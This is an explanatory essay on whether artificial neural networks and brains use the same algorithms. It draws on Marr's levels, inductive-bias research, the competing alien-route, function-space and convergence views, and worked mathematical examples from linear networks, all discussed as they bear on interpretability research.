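# Do artificial networks and brains reach intelligence in different ways? The evidence, and what it means for interpreting AI

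## Functions, algorithms and representations in brains and artificial networks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose design is loosely based on the nerve cells of animals. They can now recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and hold conversations, which until recently only brains could do. Neuroscientists, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether networks and brains do these things in the same way. Some think artificial networks work differently from any animal's brain. Others think capable systems develop much the same internal solutions, and a third group thinks the answer depends on what each kind of system learns to do. The disagreement matters to people who study how AI systems work internally, because they borrow many of their methods and ideas from brain research.

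### How networks and brains acquire their abilities

An artificial network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. *Deep learning for computational biology* describes one popular rule, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The arrangement of units and connections is the network's architecture. The weights start out random, so the network does nothing useful at first.

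Training changes the weights. Engineers choose a task and a measure of error, called the loss. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights by a small step to lower the loss, and repeats with another batch. Nobody writes the steps that the finished network uses to solve its task. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, the main task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Developers then train the models further on problems where success can be checked and rewarded, and on what users like.

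A brain's abilities come from three processes that run on very different timescales. Evolution selects genomes over many generations, development builds a nervous system from the genome, and learning alters connections during the animal's life. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, attributes most of these abilities to the first two. He argues that animals are born with highly structured wiring, which produces much of their behaviour directly and lets them learn the rest quickly. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the examples of spiders that build webs soon after birth and young monkeys that already fear snakes. A genome is far too small to list every connection in such a brain, so it must contain compressed instructions for the wiring. Zador's claim that most ability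 is innate is easier to accept for a spider than for a child learning to read, though the child's brain does not start with random connections either.

Training has to give a network what an animal gets from both evolution and learning. Comparing the amount of text a language model needs with the amount of speech a child hears therefore leaves out whatever the child's genome supplied.

The learning rules probably differ as well. Artificial networks get their gradients from backpropagation, which carries error information backwards through all the layers. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, consider an exact version of this implausible in the brain, where synapses learn from local signals. The brain may still minimise cost functions, as Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and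 Neuroscience*, but they propose that it has many, which vary between regions and over development.

### Marr's three levels

Most of the vocabulary for comparing brains and artificial networks comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The sum 27 + 35 can illustrate all three.

Suppose two people add 27 and 35. One works in columns, adding 7 and 5 to get 12, writing 2 and carrying 1, then adding 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. The other rounds 27 up to 30, adds 35 to get 65, and subtracts the extra 3. Both compute the same *function*, the mapping from inputs to outputs, which here pairs any two numbers with their sum. But they use different *algorithms*, the steps that lead from input to output. Either algorithm could run in someone's head, on paper or in a chip. These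 would be different *implementations*, the ways that physical parts, or the units and connections in a network, carry out the steps.

Marr grouped algorithms with representations because the steps of an algorithm depend on the format of the data. Column addition on decimal digits carries when a column reaches ten. An electronic calculator may store 27 as 11011 and 35 as 100011, in which case it carries at two. In a brain or a network, a *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces, such as the firing rates across a patch of visual cortex when a monkey sees a picture of a face, or the list of numbers in one layer of a network given the same picture.

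Marr's top level, the computational one, differs slightly from "function" in this sense. Ku and colleagues define it by the problem a system has to solve and the ideal solution to that problem. The function is what the system actually computes, including its mistakes, so it can differ from the ideal solution. Ku and colleagues report an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. GPT-4 was therefore computing a function other than counting, with traces of next-token prediction in it.

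The dispute about brains and networks mostly concerns the algorithm that a trained network carries out, although some writers apply Marr's levels to the learning process and use "algorithm" to mean the training procedure. A useful description of a trained network's algorithm has to identify what the activity stands for and what each stage does with it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly dismisses as trivial the description that the network multiplies by its weights, layer after layer. That is true of every such network whatever the task, just as "neurons fire" is true of every brain.

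### What a system can learn, and what it is likely to learn

A system's *function space* is the set of functions it can compute, together with how likely it is to learn each one. We can narrow this space in steps, from all the functions the architecture can compute, to those that training tends to produce, to those that training produces for a particular task and dataset.

A network with seven yes-or-no inputs can receive 2⁷ = 128 different input combinations. If it has one yes-or-no output, each function it could compute assigns a yes or a no to every combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) built such a network with two inner layers of 40 units each and checked that it could express almost all of these functions. Capacity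 alone therefore barely limits which function the network could end up computing.

Some functions are far easier for a network to reach than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. By extrapolating from a curve fitted to these counts, they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a compression program can considerably shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

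Then come the task and the data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the remaining 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all 64 training answers, so the data alone settle nothing about the rest, and a learner that picked among those functions at random did no better than chance. For a learner with preferences, the probability of ending up at function *f* after seeing data *S* is

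P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*) if *f* fits every example, and 0 if it does not,

where P(*f*) is how often random weights produce *f*, and P(*S*) is the sum of P(*f*) over all the functions that fit. The data strike functions out, and the preference built into P(*f*) ranks the survivors. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity, by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, the trained networks did significantly worse on simple targets. On very complex targets the networks did poorly either way. The formula describes random sampling of weights, and gradient training matches it only approximately, so it is a guide to what training finds and no exact law.

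An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning system prefer some functions over others that fit its data equally well. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which rule functions out, from soft preferences, which make them less likely. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, has a hard restriction because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, so an object should get the same treatment wherever it appears. A transformer, the design behind language models, has no such restriction. Yet Wilson cites a finding that, after training, vision transformers can treat shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks do. The restrictions built into an architecture are therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn.

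The same steps apply to an animal. Its senses and anatomy limit which functions it can compute. For example, a bee's eye detects ultraviolet light but not red, so a bee can't learn to sort flowers by how red they are. Evolution and development then make some of the remaining functions almost certain to appear, such as web-building in spiders, and experience determines others. In these terms, the genome's instructions for wiring the brain are a very strong inductive bias.

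### Three ways to differ

Two systems can compute different functions, as the bee and a person do when they look at the same flower. They can also compute the same function with different algorithms, as the two people adding 27 and 35 do, or run the same algorithm on different hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, illustrates the last case with a Python program on a laptop, its C++ counterpart on a PC, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

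Arguments about brains and AI often draw conclusions about one of these from facts about another. The easiest mistake is to infer a difference in algorithm from a difference in hardware. As the index cards show, different hardware can run the same algorithm, so networks' lack of neurotransmitters and brains' lack of graphics chips do not prove that they think differently. The inference is sometimes right, though, because hardware can limit which algorithms are available. Whittington and Dorrell point out that a computer needs chemically treated silicon, but the treatment does not affect which programs it can run, whereas finite memory rules some out. They suspect that only a few facts about biology limit the brain's algorithms in this way, chiefly that firing rates cannot be negative and that energy is scarce. They say this thesis is far from proven, especially in vision, where nobody yet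 knows the brain's algorithm.

When a network makes a mistake no human would make, it certainly computes a different function from humans, but the mistake doesn't show how far their methods differ. Someone who adds in columns but always forgets to carry gets 52 for 27 + 35. That person computes a different function from a competent adder, by nearly the same algorithm. Conversely, a competent adder who rounds and then adjusts gets the same answers as one who works in columns, but shares few of the steps.

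Two systems with equal test scores may still give different outputs for inputs the test left out. Even if their outputs matched on every input, they could still use different algorithms. Whittington and Dorrell mention networks that learned modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by converting the numbers into waves, which differs from the method people learn at school.

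Two networks can carry out the same computation while their individual units behave quite differently, because shuffling the units, or distributing the same information across them differently, can leave the result unchanged. Whether two representations count as alike therefore depends on the choice of similarity measure, so looking inside brains and artificial networks does not by itself settle whether they work the same way.

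### The positions in the dispute

The *alien-route view* is that artificial networks do what animals do, but with different algorithms. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes close to this view in *The space of minds*, where he describes animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible intelligences, and language models as humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence. The differences he lists include the substrate, the learning algorithm and the fixed weights of a deployed model. He thinks the most important difference is the pressure that shaped each system. The need to survive shaped animals, while language models were trained to imitate text, solve problems and please users. These different pressures are a reason to expect different functions, and different algorithms only as a consequence.

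It would fit equally well under the *function-space view*, which holds that brains and artificial networks differ first in which functions they can learn and are pushed to learn, so their solutions agree only where those functions overlap. The name is a convenient label for a family of arguments. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) makes one of these arguments without using the name. It describes a system's Umwelt, the part of the world the system can sense, understand and act upon, and predicts that systems will share some representations but not others, depending on how much the constraints on them overlap.

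According to the *convergence view*, capable systems arrive at similar internal solutions because they deal with the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), the best-known statement of this view, predicts that the similarity will grow as models get larger. The paper acknowledges that two models can agree on all their training data and still represent it differently, but argues that a bias towards simple solutions will make their representations converge.

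These positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share a few basic features, such as some way of registering a solid obstacle, but they dispute how much is shared and why. The same observation can also fit several positions. If a network and a human brain respond similarly to photographs, that may be because both have captured the structure of the world, or because people took the photographs and chose the categories.

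Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a trained network's weights and activity to find the algorithms it has learned. How far they can rely on neuroscience as a guide depends on whether networks and brains reach intelligence in different ways. Suppose neuroscientists established how the visual cortex recognises a face. On the convergence view, their explanation would be a good first guess about how a capable vision network does it. On the alien-route view, it would more likely mislead. On the function-space view, a researcher would first have to check that the network had learned the same function, under similar pressures.

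Methods transfer between brains and artificial networks more easily than findings do. Disabling a part to see what fails, or reading information off internal activity, requires only a system whose parts a researcher can reach, and interpretability researchers already do both. Interpreting the results is harder. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes work by the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her colleagues, who found units in an image-recognition network that responded only to particular objects. In a brain, such cells would look like part of how recognition works. But the team traced the flow of information through the network and found that those units had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify things.

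## Arguments from how brains and artificial networks are made

The insides of brains and artificial networks are hard to interpret, so many writers argue from how each system came about instead. Inferring a system's algorithms from its history requires a further premise about how closely its origin determines the way it works. Each position in the dispute relies on some version of that premise.

### The argument for an alien route

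Karpathy's first essay on the subject, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), responds to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Sutton wants AI that learns as animals do, by acting in the world, and thinks researchers would be almost done if they understood a squirrel. Karpathy replies that no animal learns from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement-learning program would, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on text from the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it gives the network a reasonable starting point for later training on rewards.

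He describes the resulting systems as ghosts, imperfect replicas of humanity distilled from its documents. He doesn't set out a formal argument about algorithms, but his essays suggest one:

1. Very different pressures, learning procedures and hardware produced animals and language models.
2. Systems with such different origins carry out their tasks with different algorithms.
3. So language models do what animals do with different algorithms.

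The first premise is hard to dispute. In *The space of minds*, published in November 2025, Karpathy lists what shaped animals: physical danger, competition for status and mates, the social need to keep track of what others are thinking, and the benefits of curiosity and play. An animal that fails at any vital task may die, which pushes it towards general ability. Language models have failed at tasks as easy as counting the r's in "strawberry", Karpathy's example, but such failures don't kill them, so their abilities are more uneven and depend on what their training happened to include. Pretraining also gives the network the correct output at every step, whereas animals watch demonstrations but almost never have their movements controlled for them. The closest case Karpathy can think of is a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon.

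The second premise is much less secure. Suppose two programs must find the straight line that fits some points on a graph with the smallest total squared error. One solves an equation and gets the answer immediately. The other starts with a random line and improves it in small steps. They arrive at the same line because ordinarily only one line has the smallest error. If many lines fitted equally well, the starting point and the procedure could determine which one each program found. Origins therefore matter to the extent that a problem allows several solutions, and Karpathy doesn't address in his essays how many the problems of intelligence allow. Evolution sometimes reaches similar solutions from separate starting points. Bosch and colleagues give the example of photoreceptors, which evolved independently several times.

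Some of the differences Karpathy lists are also weaker evidence than others. For the learning algorithms he writes "SGD vs ???", meaning the gradient training described earlier versus whatever brains do. It's difficult to argue that an unknown learning rule must lead to different results.

His case is stronger when it rests on hardware. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes the differences in detail. Brains keep track of time and recent events partly through recurrent connections, loops that feed activity back into the network. A transformer has no such loops. It labels each token with its position in the text, and it calculates how strongly every pair of tokens is related by multiplying one set of activities by another. This would be awkward for neurons, since the standard operation in neural networks multiplies activities by connection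 strengths. A brain is therefore unlikely to follow a transformer's calculation step by step.

That still leaves open whether the two share an algorithm on a larger scale. As the essay points out, a transformer makes up for its lack of working memory by adding its own output to its input and reading the whole text again. Someone who writes down the carried 1 while adding 27 and 35 does something similar, and the person and the transformer could both be adding in columns. In the essay's most vivid example, ChatGPT couldn't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without running a separate program, which is a difference in function.

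Karpathy considers the objective more important than all these differences because he thinks it determines where a system ends up in the long run. But language models are trained to imitate human text, which partly weakens the case that they work differently from people. When the training text includes worked sums, the model has to predict the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Human text therefore pushes models towards computing the same functions as people and, where people show their working, somewhat towards using the same algorithms. Karpathy accepts part of this, saying that humanity's contact with this new intelligence is "muddled" because the models are still rooted in human artefacts.

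Pretraining is also less like evolution than the slogan suggests. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on a method for acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms, but answered that AI developers want to build useful things, not animals. Patel's contrast seems too sharp, since the zebra's genome provides a working skill as well as a way of learning. Still, his objection adds another difference to the first premise.

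Karpathy's concessions matter more for the conclusion. He thinks further training might move ghosts towards animals, and describes the gap as a difference in starting points, not a fundamental incompatibility. He thinks it equally possible that they will diverge permanently, as planes did from birds. In the interview with Patel, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he was "very hesitant" to take inspiration from brains because developers aren't running the process that made them, but he also said developers should make models a bit more animal-like. If they can do so by training alone, then a model's origin doesn't permanently fix its algorithms, and the alien-route view becomes a claim about today's models and training methods. Even the comparison with planes leaves room for common principles, because planes and birds both stay up by using wings to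 push air downwards. Understanding a bird's wing would therefore help someone understand a plane's wing, though not its engines.

### The argument from overlapping constraints

Bosch and colleagues offer the most developed version of the function-space view. They borrow the term Umwelt from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and argue that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. *Ecological constraints* shape the Umwelt. For an animal, these include its surroundings, senses, goals and energy supply, and the actions its body allows. For a network, they include the architecture, training data and learning objective.

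These constraints force compromises. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and processing the whole scene that sharply would require a brain roughly ten times as large. An animal that needs to escape from a blur rushing towards it also wouldn't have time to process the extra detail. A predator may need that detail, depending on how it hunts, even though processing it takes a larger brain and more time. Similarly, a network that learns to identify dog breeds detects different features from one that learns to find tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world.

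Bosch and colleagues expect *partial alignment*, in which some systems share some representations, because the constraints on any two systems overlap only in part. Two people's visual systems may both separate faces from other objects but differ in how they encode a face's identity. A fly's visual system would have less in common with either.

Researchers have nevertheless found surprisingly close matches between human brains and networks with very different designs. Bosch and colleagues think this is because the networks were less varied than they looked. People took the photographs, chose which objects to name, and based the architectures on ideas from the visual system, such as processing in successive stages. All these models, they argue, "inhabit a human-centric Umwelt". On this account, concluding from these models that all capable systems converge would be like studying only French,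 Spanish and Italian and concluding that every language comes from Latin.

Bosch and colleagues argue against universal convergence because many differences between systems are systematic and look like adaptations to particular circumstances. If every system were heading for the same best representation, they reason, the remaining differences should look like random error. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. The Bogong moth has neurons that serve as a star compass. People with long childhood experience of Pokémon may develop a region of visual cortex for its characters. Many image-recognition networks rely more on texture than people do.

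This is persuasive against the claim that all existing systems share one set of representations. It's less persuasive against the claim that sufficiently capable systems would share one, since a moth has a small brain and a narrow range of experience. Bosch and colleagues reply that extra brain capacity and data would not give a bee human representations, which is plausible but untested. They also mention that networks can differ when only their random starting weights do. This example helps their opponents, because starting weights aren't among the constraints Bosch and colleagues list, and the differences look very much like the random variation that they say the convergence view predicts.

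The hypothesis also risks being too easy to defend. It allows for a few universal representations, and for systems in apparently different circumstances to find similar solutions because their constraints overlap "on a deeper structural level", which is how Bosch and colleagues explain the repeated evolution of photoreceptors. A supporter could therefore explain any match after the fact by looking for a deep enough overlap. A fair test requires researchers to say beforehand which constraints two systems share and how closely their representations should match.

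Bosch and colleagues suggest studying a much wider range of networks, including some with other architectures and objectives and some trained on data from senses such as smell and echolocation. The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if networks with little human influence on their data, design and goals matched human brains as well as current ones do. It would also fail if the differences between systems were unrelated to the differences in their constraints. The comparison would need a sensitive measure, though. Researchers often use an *encoding model*, a fitted mapping (usually linear) that predicts brain activity from a network's activity. With enough adjustable parameters, such a mapping can make different networks look equally brain-like.

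Even if the hypothesis passed such a test, it would be a better guide to what a network represents than to how it computes, because two systems with the same Umwelt could make the same distinctions through different steps.

### The argument from a shared world and a shared way of learning

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes the similarity between brains and networks to their shared task of extracting the underlying structure of images, text and sounds. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that a system must predict its surroundings to persist, that predicting well with limited resources requires compression, and that compression favours features that stay reliable when conditions change. It adds that these features tend to correspond to real causes only under further conditions, including that many of the changes come from interventions in the world.

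Whether this leads to the same features in every system depends on which conditions change. Colour may be a reliable sign of ripe fruit for a monkey feeding by day, but it's little use to a bat hunting insects in the dark. If systems have to cope with different changes, the same principle will lead to different features, as Bosch and colleagues would expect.

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) place brains and artificial networks in a family of "direct-fit" models, which learn by adjusting huge numbers of parameters to fit huge numbers of examples, without explicitly modelling the rules behind them. They acknowledge large differences in architecture, learning rules and objectives. Their argument depends on brains having the resources for this kind of learning. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable synapses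 each, or about 300 million parameters, and a child hears several million words a year.

In a demonstration of direct fitting, a network with three inner layers of 300 units was trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, but when tested on *x* from −15 to 15, it failed everywhere outside the training range. It had learned to interpolate, or fill in between examples, but not the rule. A second network, which had to continue waves of different frequencies over time, likewise managed new frequencies of 3 and 4 cycles per second, which lay within its training range, but not 1, 2, 5 or 6.

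Hasson and colleagues then replaced the curve outside the original range with an arbitrary one that no simple formula described, and retrained the first network on 30,000 points from −15 to 15. It now predicted new points accurately across the whole range. They conclude that a system with broad enough experience can predict well without learning the rule, and that in a messy world there may be no simple rule to learn.

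Hasson and colleagues apply the same idea to faces. Google's FaceNet learned from 200 million images of 8 million people, while a typical person knows about 5,000 faces. They predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it trained on 5,000 faces. They also expect that training it on Western faces alone would make it worse at recognising East Asian ones, as happens with people who have seen mostly Western faces.

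The sine-wave experiments used only artificial networks, so they show that direct fitting works, not that brains use it. The figures for synapses and words suggest that direct fitting is feasible for brains, but other kinds of learning could use the same resources. Members of one family can also reach different solutions. In the face example, a single architecture acquires different abilities from different data. Hasson and colleagues also say that there is no one correct way to fit the world; for example, a cat can use a chair as a step up to the kitchen counter, while a person uses it as a seat. Their argument supports a common type of learning process, and its implications for what is learned are close to the function-space view.

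Hasson and colleagues also set a limit on their argument. People can discover general rules and apply them in situations unlike any they have met, while the networks of the time, the researchers say, failed "miserably" to generalise across contexts. The researchers don't know how far this kind of reasoning goes beyond direct fitting. Their example of a language model was GPT-2, from 2019, so their verdict on networks needs checking against later models.

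Karpathy compares evolution to an outer round of training that prepares the brain for learning during life, as do Hasson and colleagues. Karpathy emphasises that evolution and AI developers select for different things, while Hasson and colleagues stress that both processes fit a system to its environment by blind trial and adjustment. Both points are correct, so the comparison alone can't show whether the resulting algorithms are alike.

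### Whether similar histories imply similar mechanisms

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, take the comparison further. A modeller tries many network designs, keeps the one that performs best and trains its weights. Similarly, evolution produced many kinds of brain, those that worked well enough survived, and learning adjusts their connections. Cao and Yamins argue that it shouldn't be so surprising if these two searches found similar solutions to the same problem. Their argument would help explain why Yamins and colleagues (2014) could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex with a network trained only to classify objects.

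Using a trained network as a model of the brain assumes that evolution or learning optimised the brain for the same ability as the network. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, the philosopher Elber-Dorozko thinks this is often false. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and so builds the best heater she can, a radiator. Both warm up when connected to electricity, and their temperatures may be correlated. But the radiator is a poor guide to how the bulb works, because the bulb produces heat as a side effect of producing light.

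Chess may be a side effect of this sort, since no brain evolved to play it. Other abilities are too narrow to have been shaped separately. A network that only has to distinguish zebras from tigers could label anything black and white a zebra. People couldn't rely on that rule, because they also need to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Similarly, a machine built only to swim well would probably resemble a fish, and studying it would reveal little about how people swim, because human bodies also have to walk.

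Object recognition is a more serious case, because animals clearly need to identify objects. But Yamins and colleagues trained their network on still images of objects against unrelated backgrounds. Elber-Dorozko suggests that animals have adapted to pick out useful information from moving scenes, where context helps and they can act. So the network and the monkey may be under different pressures even when both can identify the object in a picture.

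Cao and Yamins reply with the *contravariance principle*, the claim that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions. If the task is hard enough, an imperfect match between histories may not matter. Elber-Dorozko answers that chess is hard, yet people believe that IBM's Deep Blue played it differently from humans. This counts against a version of the principle that covers every possible solution. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because engineers programmed Deep Blue to search through enormous numbers of moves rather than letting it find its own method. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) restricts the claim to minimal solutions, which may exclude programs like Deep Blue.

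A correlation shows that neural activity is related to a proposed calculation, but many different calculations can correlate with the same activity. This weakens another reply, that a network's match with neural recordings shows it has the right mechanism, whatever its history. Elber-Dorozko points to a study with Loewenstein that tested this kind of inference. Many experiments had reported neurons that represent "action values", or how rewarding each available choice is. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that contained no action values, but the standard analyses still detected them.

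Selection history is still useful evidence. Elber-Dorozko cites two cases in which researchers built a model to perform a function and biologists then found strong evidence for the same mechanism in an animal. One is a circuit in birds that locates sounds from the delay between the two ears, and the other is a circuit in flies that tracks which way the head is pointing. In both cases, the animal plausibly evolved to perform the same function as the model. Inferring similar mechanisms from similar histories looks safest when the functions match this closely. Elber-Dorozko also accepts that systems with different histories can work in the same way, so an unusual history is some evidence for an alien algorithm but not proof.

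### Where the positions make different predictions

We can't determine from these arguments how much freedom a task leaves in how it is solved, but the positions predict different experimental results. Karpathy makes few specific predictions, so the table lists what the alien-route view would have to predict to differ from its rivals.

| Test | Alien-route view | Function-space view | Convergence view |
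|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Networks and people diverge even after similar experience and training goals | They diverge mainly where their experience or goals differed | They agree more as networks become more capable |
| Larger models | Internal differences persist or grow | Differences persist unless the constraints also become more alike | Differences shrink |
| Training under non-human constraints | Changing the data and goals does not remove the difference in algorithms | Networks resemble whichever animals share their constraints | Capable networks still arrive at the same core representations |

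Unfamiliar inputs are useful because different algorithms can give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs elsewhere. But a single failure proves little. Hasson and colleagues would expect any direct-fit system, including a brain, to fail outside the range of its experience, so researchers need to know what each system has already encountered. If a network failed on side views of faces after seeing only front views, more varied training might fix it. A failure that persisted after the network had seen the same range of faces as a person would be better evidence for the alien-route view.

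The effect of scale is harder to isolate, because developers usually train larger models on more human data. If larger models resemble people more closely, the reason could be their greater capability or their greater exposure to human photographs and writing. To separate the two, researchers would have to enlarge models while keeping the source of the data fixed, and do the same with data that has little to do with people. Bosch and colleagues consider a huge model that combines every Umwelt. They expect that only part of it would match any one species, and that it would need a way to select the information relevant to the situation. The convergence view could therefore be right that such a model contains human-like representations, but still be a poor guide to how the whole model works.

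The clearest way to separate the function-space view from the convergence view is to train capable networks under constraints that have little to do with humans. If the function-space view is right, a network that learned to hunt insects from sonar echoes should resemble a bat more than a person. To separate the function-space view from the alien-route view, engineers would instead need to give a network experience, goals and a body as close to a child's as possible. If it learned the same functions as the child but computed them by different steps, Karpathy's emphasis on the objective would be misplaced, and hardware or learning rules would be more likely to explain the difference.

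## Mathematical results on what a task fixes inside a network

Different histories can lead to different algorithms for a task only if the task has more than one solution. For simple networks, researchers can work out exactly which solutions exist and how much they differ internally.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the theory of neural networks began with a different question, namely which functions simple models can represent. The best-known answer is *universal approximation*, the result that a network with one inner layer and enough units can come as close as you like to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. ReLUs, the units described earlier that set negative sums to zero, each add one bend to a graph, so enough of them can trace any curve in short straight pieces.

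This theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also leaves open how the network computes the function. For example, two networks can drop the minus sign from any number *x* between −5 and 5 in different ways. One can compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Another can compute 2 × ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(5 − *x*) − 5, which flips the sign of every input and then corrects the positive ones. Whittington and Dorrell point out that, because many architectures are universal approximators, a network could in principle solve any task with any algorithm. If it uses the same algorithm as the brain, there must be some further reason.

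### A worked example

The simplest network with a hidden layer is a two-layer linear network. It multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix, W₁, to get its hidden activity, and multiplies that by a second matrix, W₂, to get its output *y*. Suppose it has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and has to copy its input, so that *y* = *x*.

In the plain solution, both layers pass the numbers on unchanged. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each produce hidden activity at distance 1 from the origin. Each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0, so the squared weights across both layers add up to 4. In a stretched solution, W₁ multiplies the first number by 10 and W₂ multiplies it by 0.1. Every input still gives the same output as in the plain solution, but the hidden distances are 10 and 1, and the squared weights add up to 10² + 1² + 0.1² + 1² = 102.01. In a third network, W₁ rotates the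 input by 45° and W₂ rotates it back.

| Network | Hidden activity for (1, 0) | Hidden activity for (0, 1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Stretched | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 102.01 |
| Rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 4 |

In general, the first layer can apply any reversible transformation as long as the second layer undoes it. Networks that differ only in this transformation give the same output for every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

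Engineers often add a penalty on squared weights during training, which rules out the stretching. A factor of *a* in the first layer requires 1/*a* in the second, and *a*² + 1/*a*² is smallest when *a* is 1. The penalty doesn't rule out the rotation, which has the same penalty as the plain solution. Rotation also preserves all distances and angles between hidden responses, so the plain and rotated networks score the same on any measure that uses only those. Their individual units still behave differently, because each plain unit responds to one input and each rotated unit responds to a mixture of both.

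Two constraints on neurons can also rule out the rotation. Firing rates can't be negative, and firing uses energy. Suppose both inputs vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The plain network's activity is never negative, but the first hidden unit in the rotated network computes (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, which can fall to −0.71. To keep that unit at zero or above, the network has to add 0.71 to its activity and subtract it again later. If energy use is the average squared activity, each plain unit uses 1/3 and each rotated unit uses 7/12, so the rotated network uses 75% more energy to do the same thing.

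This result depends on how the inputs are distributed. If the two inputs were never both extreme, they would fill a diamond instead of a square, and the rotated units would use less energy (about 0.33 against 0.58, with each unit's baseline as low as possible). Whittington and Dorrell argue that neurons in the brain, too, should each respond to a single variable only if the combinations of variables an animal meets are "square" enough. They think this explains when grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, shift their firing towards rewards.

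Swapping the two hidden units still carries no penalty. Real neurons are less interchangeable because they sit in different places, belong to different cell types and need space and energy for long connections. Whittington and Dorrell cite networks that developed realistic maps of visual features when researchers added a penalty for wiring length.

### Function and representation in linear networks

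In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found all the solutions for two-layer linear networks trained on any data, provided the hidden layer isn't too narrow. They then identified special groups of solutions, each defined by what it minimizes.

| Group of solutions | What it minimises | Does the task fix how similar the hidden responses are? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing except the error | No |
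| Least-squares | The overall input-output mapping, W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and second-layer weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights | Yes |

The similarity of two hidden responses here is their dot product, the sum of their activities multiplied unit by unit. In the first two groups, these similarities can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that places items in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly but arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. In the last two groups, the training data fix every similarity, but the hidden activity can still be rotated, so individual units can differ.

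They then asked what might push a network towards the last two groups. Good performance on new data doesn't, because a network can achieve it with almost any arrangement of hidden activity. Nor does coping with noisy inputs. Noise of variance σ² in the inputs raises the expected error by

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²,

where the double bars, squared, mean the sum of all the squared entries. Only the product W₂W₁ matters, and it is the same in the plain, stretched and rotated networks.

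Noise in the weights has a different effect. For suitably scaled noise, it raises the expected error in proportion to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant,

where X contains all the training inputs, so W₁X is the hidden activity. A faulty weight in the second layer does more damage when the hidden activity is large. A faulty weight in the first layer does more damage when the second layer amplifies it. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the training inputs and equal noise in every weight, the first two terms add up to 4 for the plain and rotated networks and 102.01 for the stretched one. Unreliable weights therefore rule out stretching, just as a weight penalty does.

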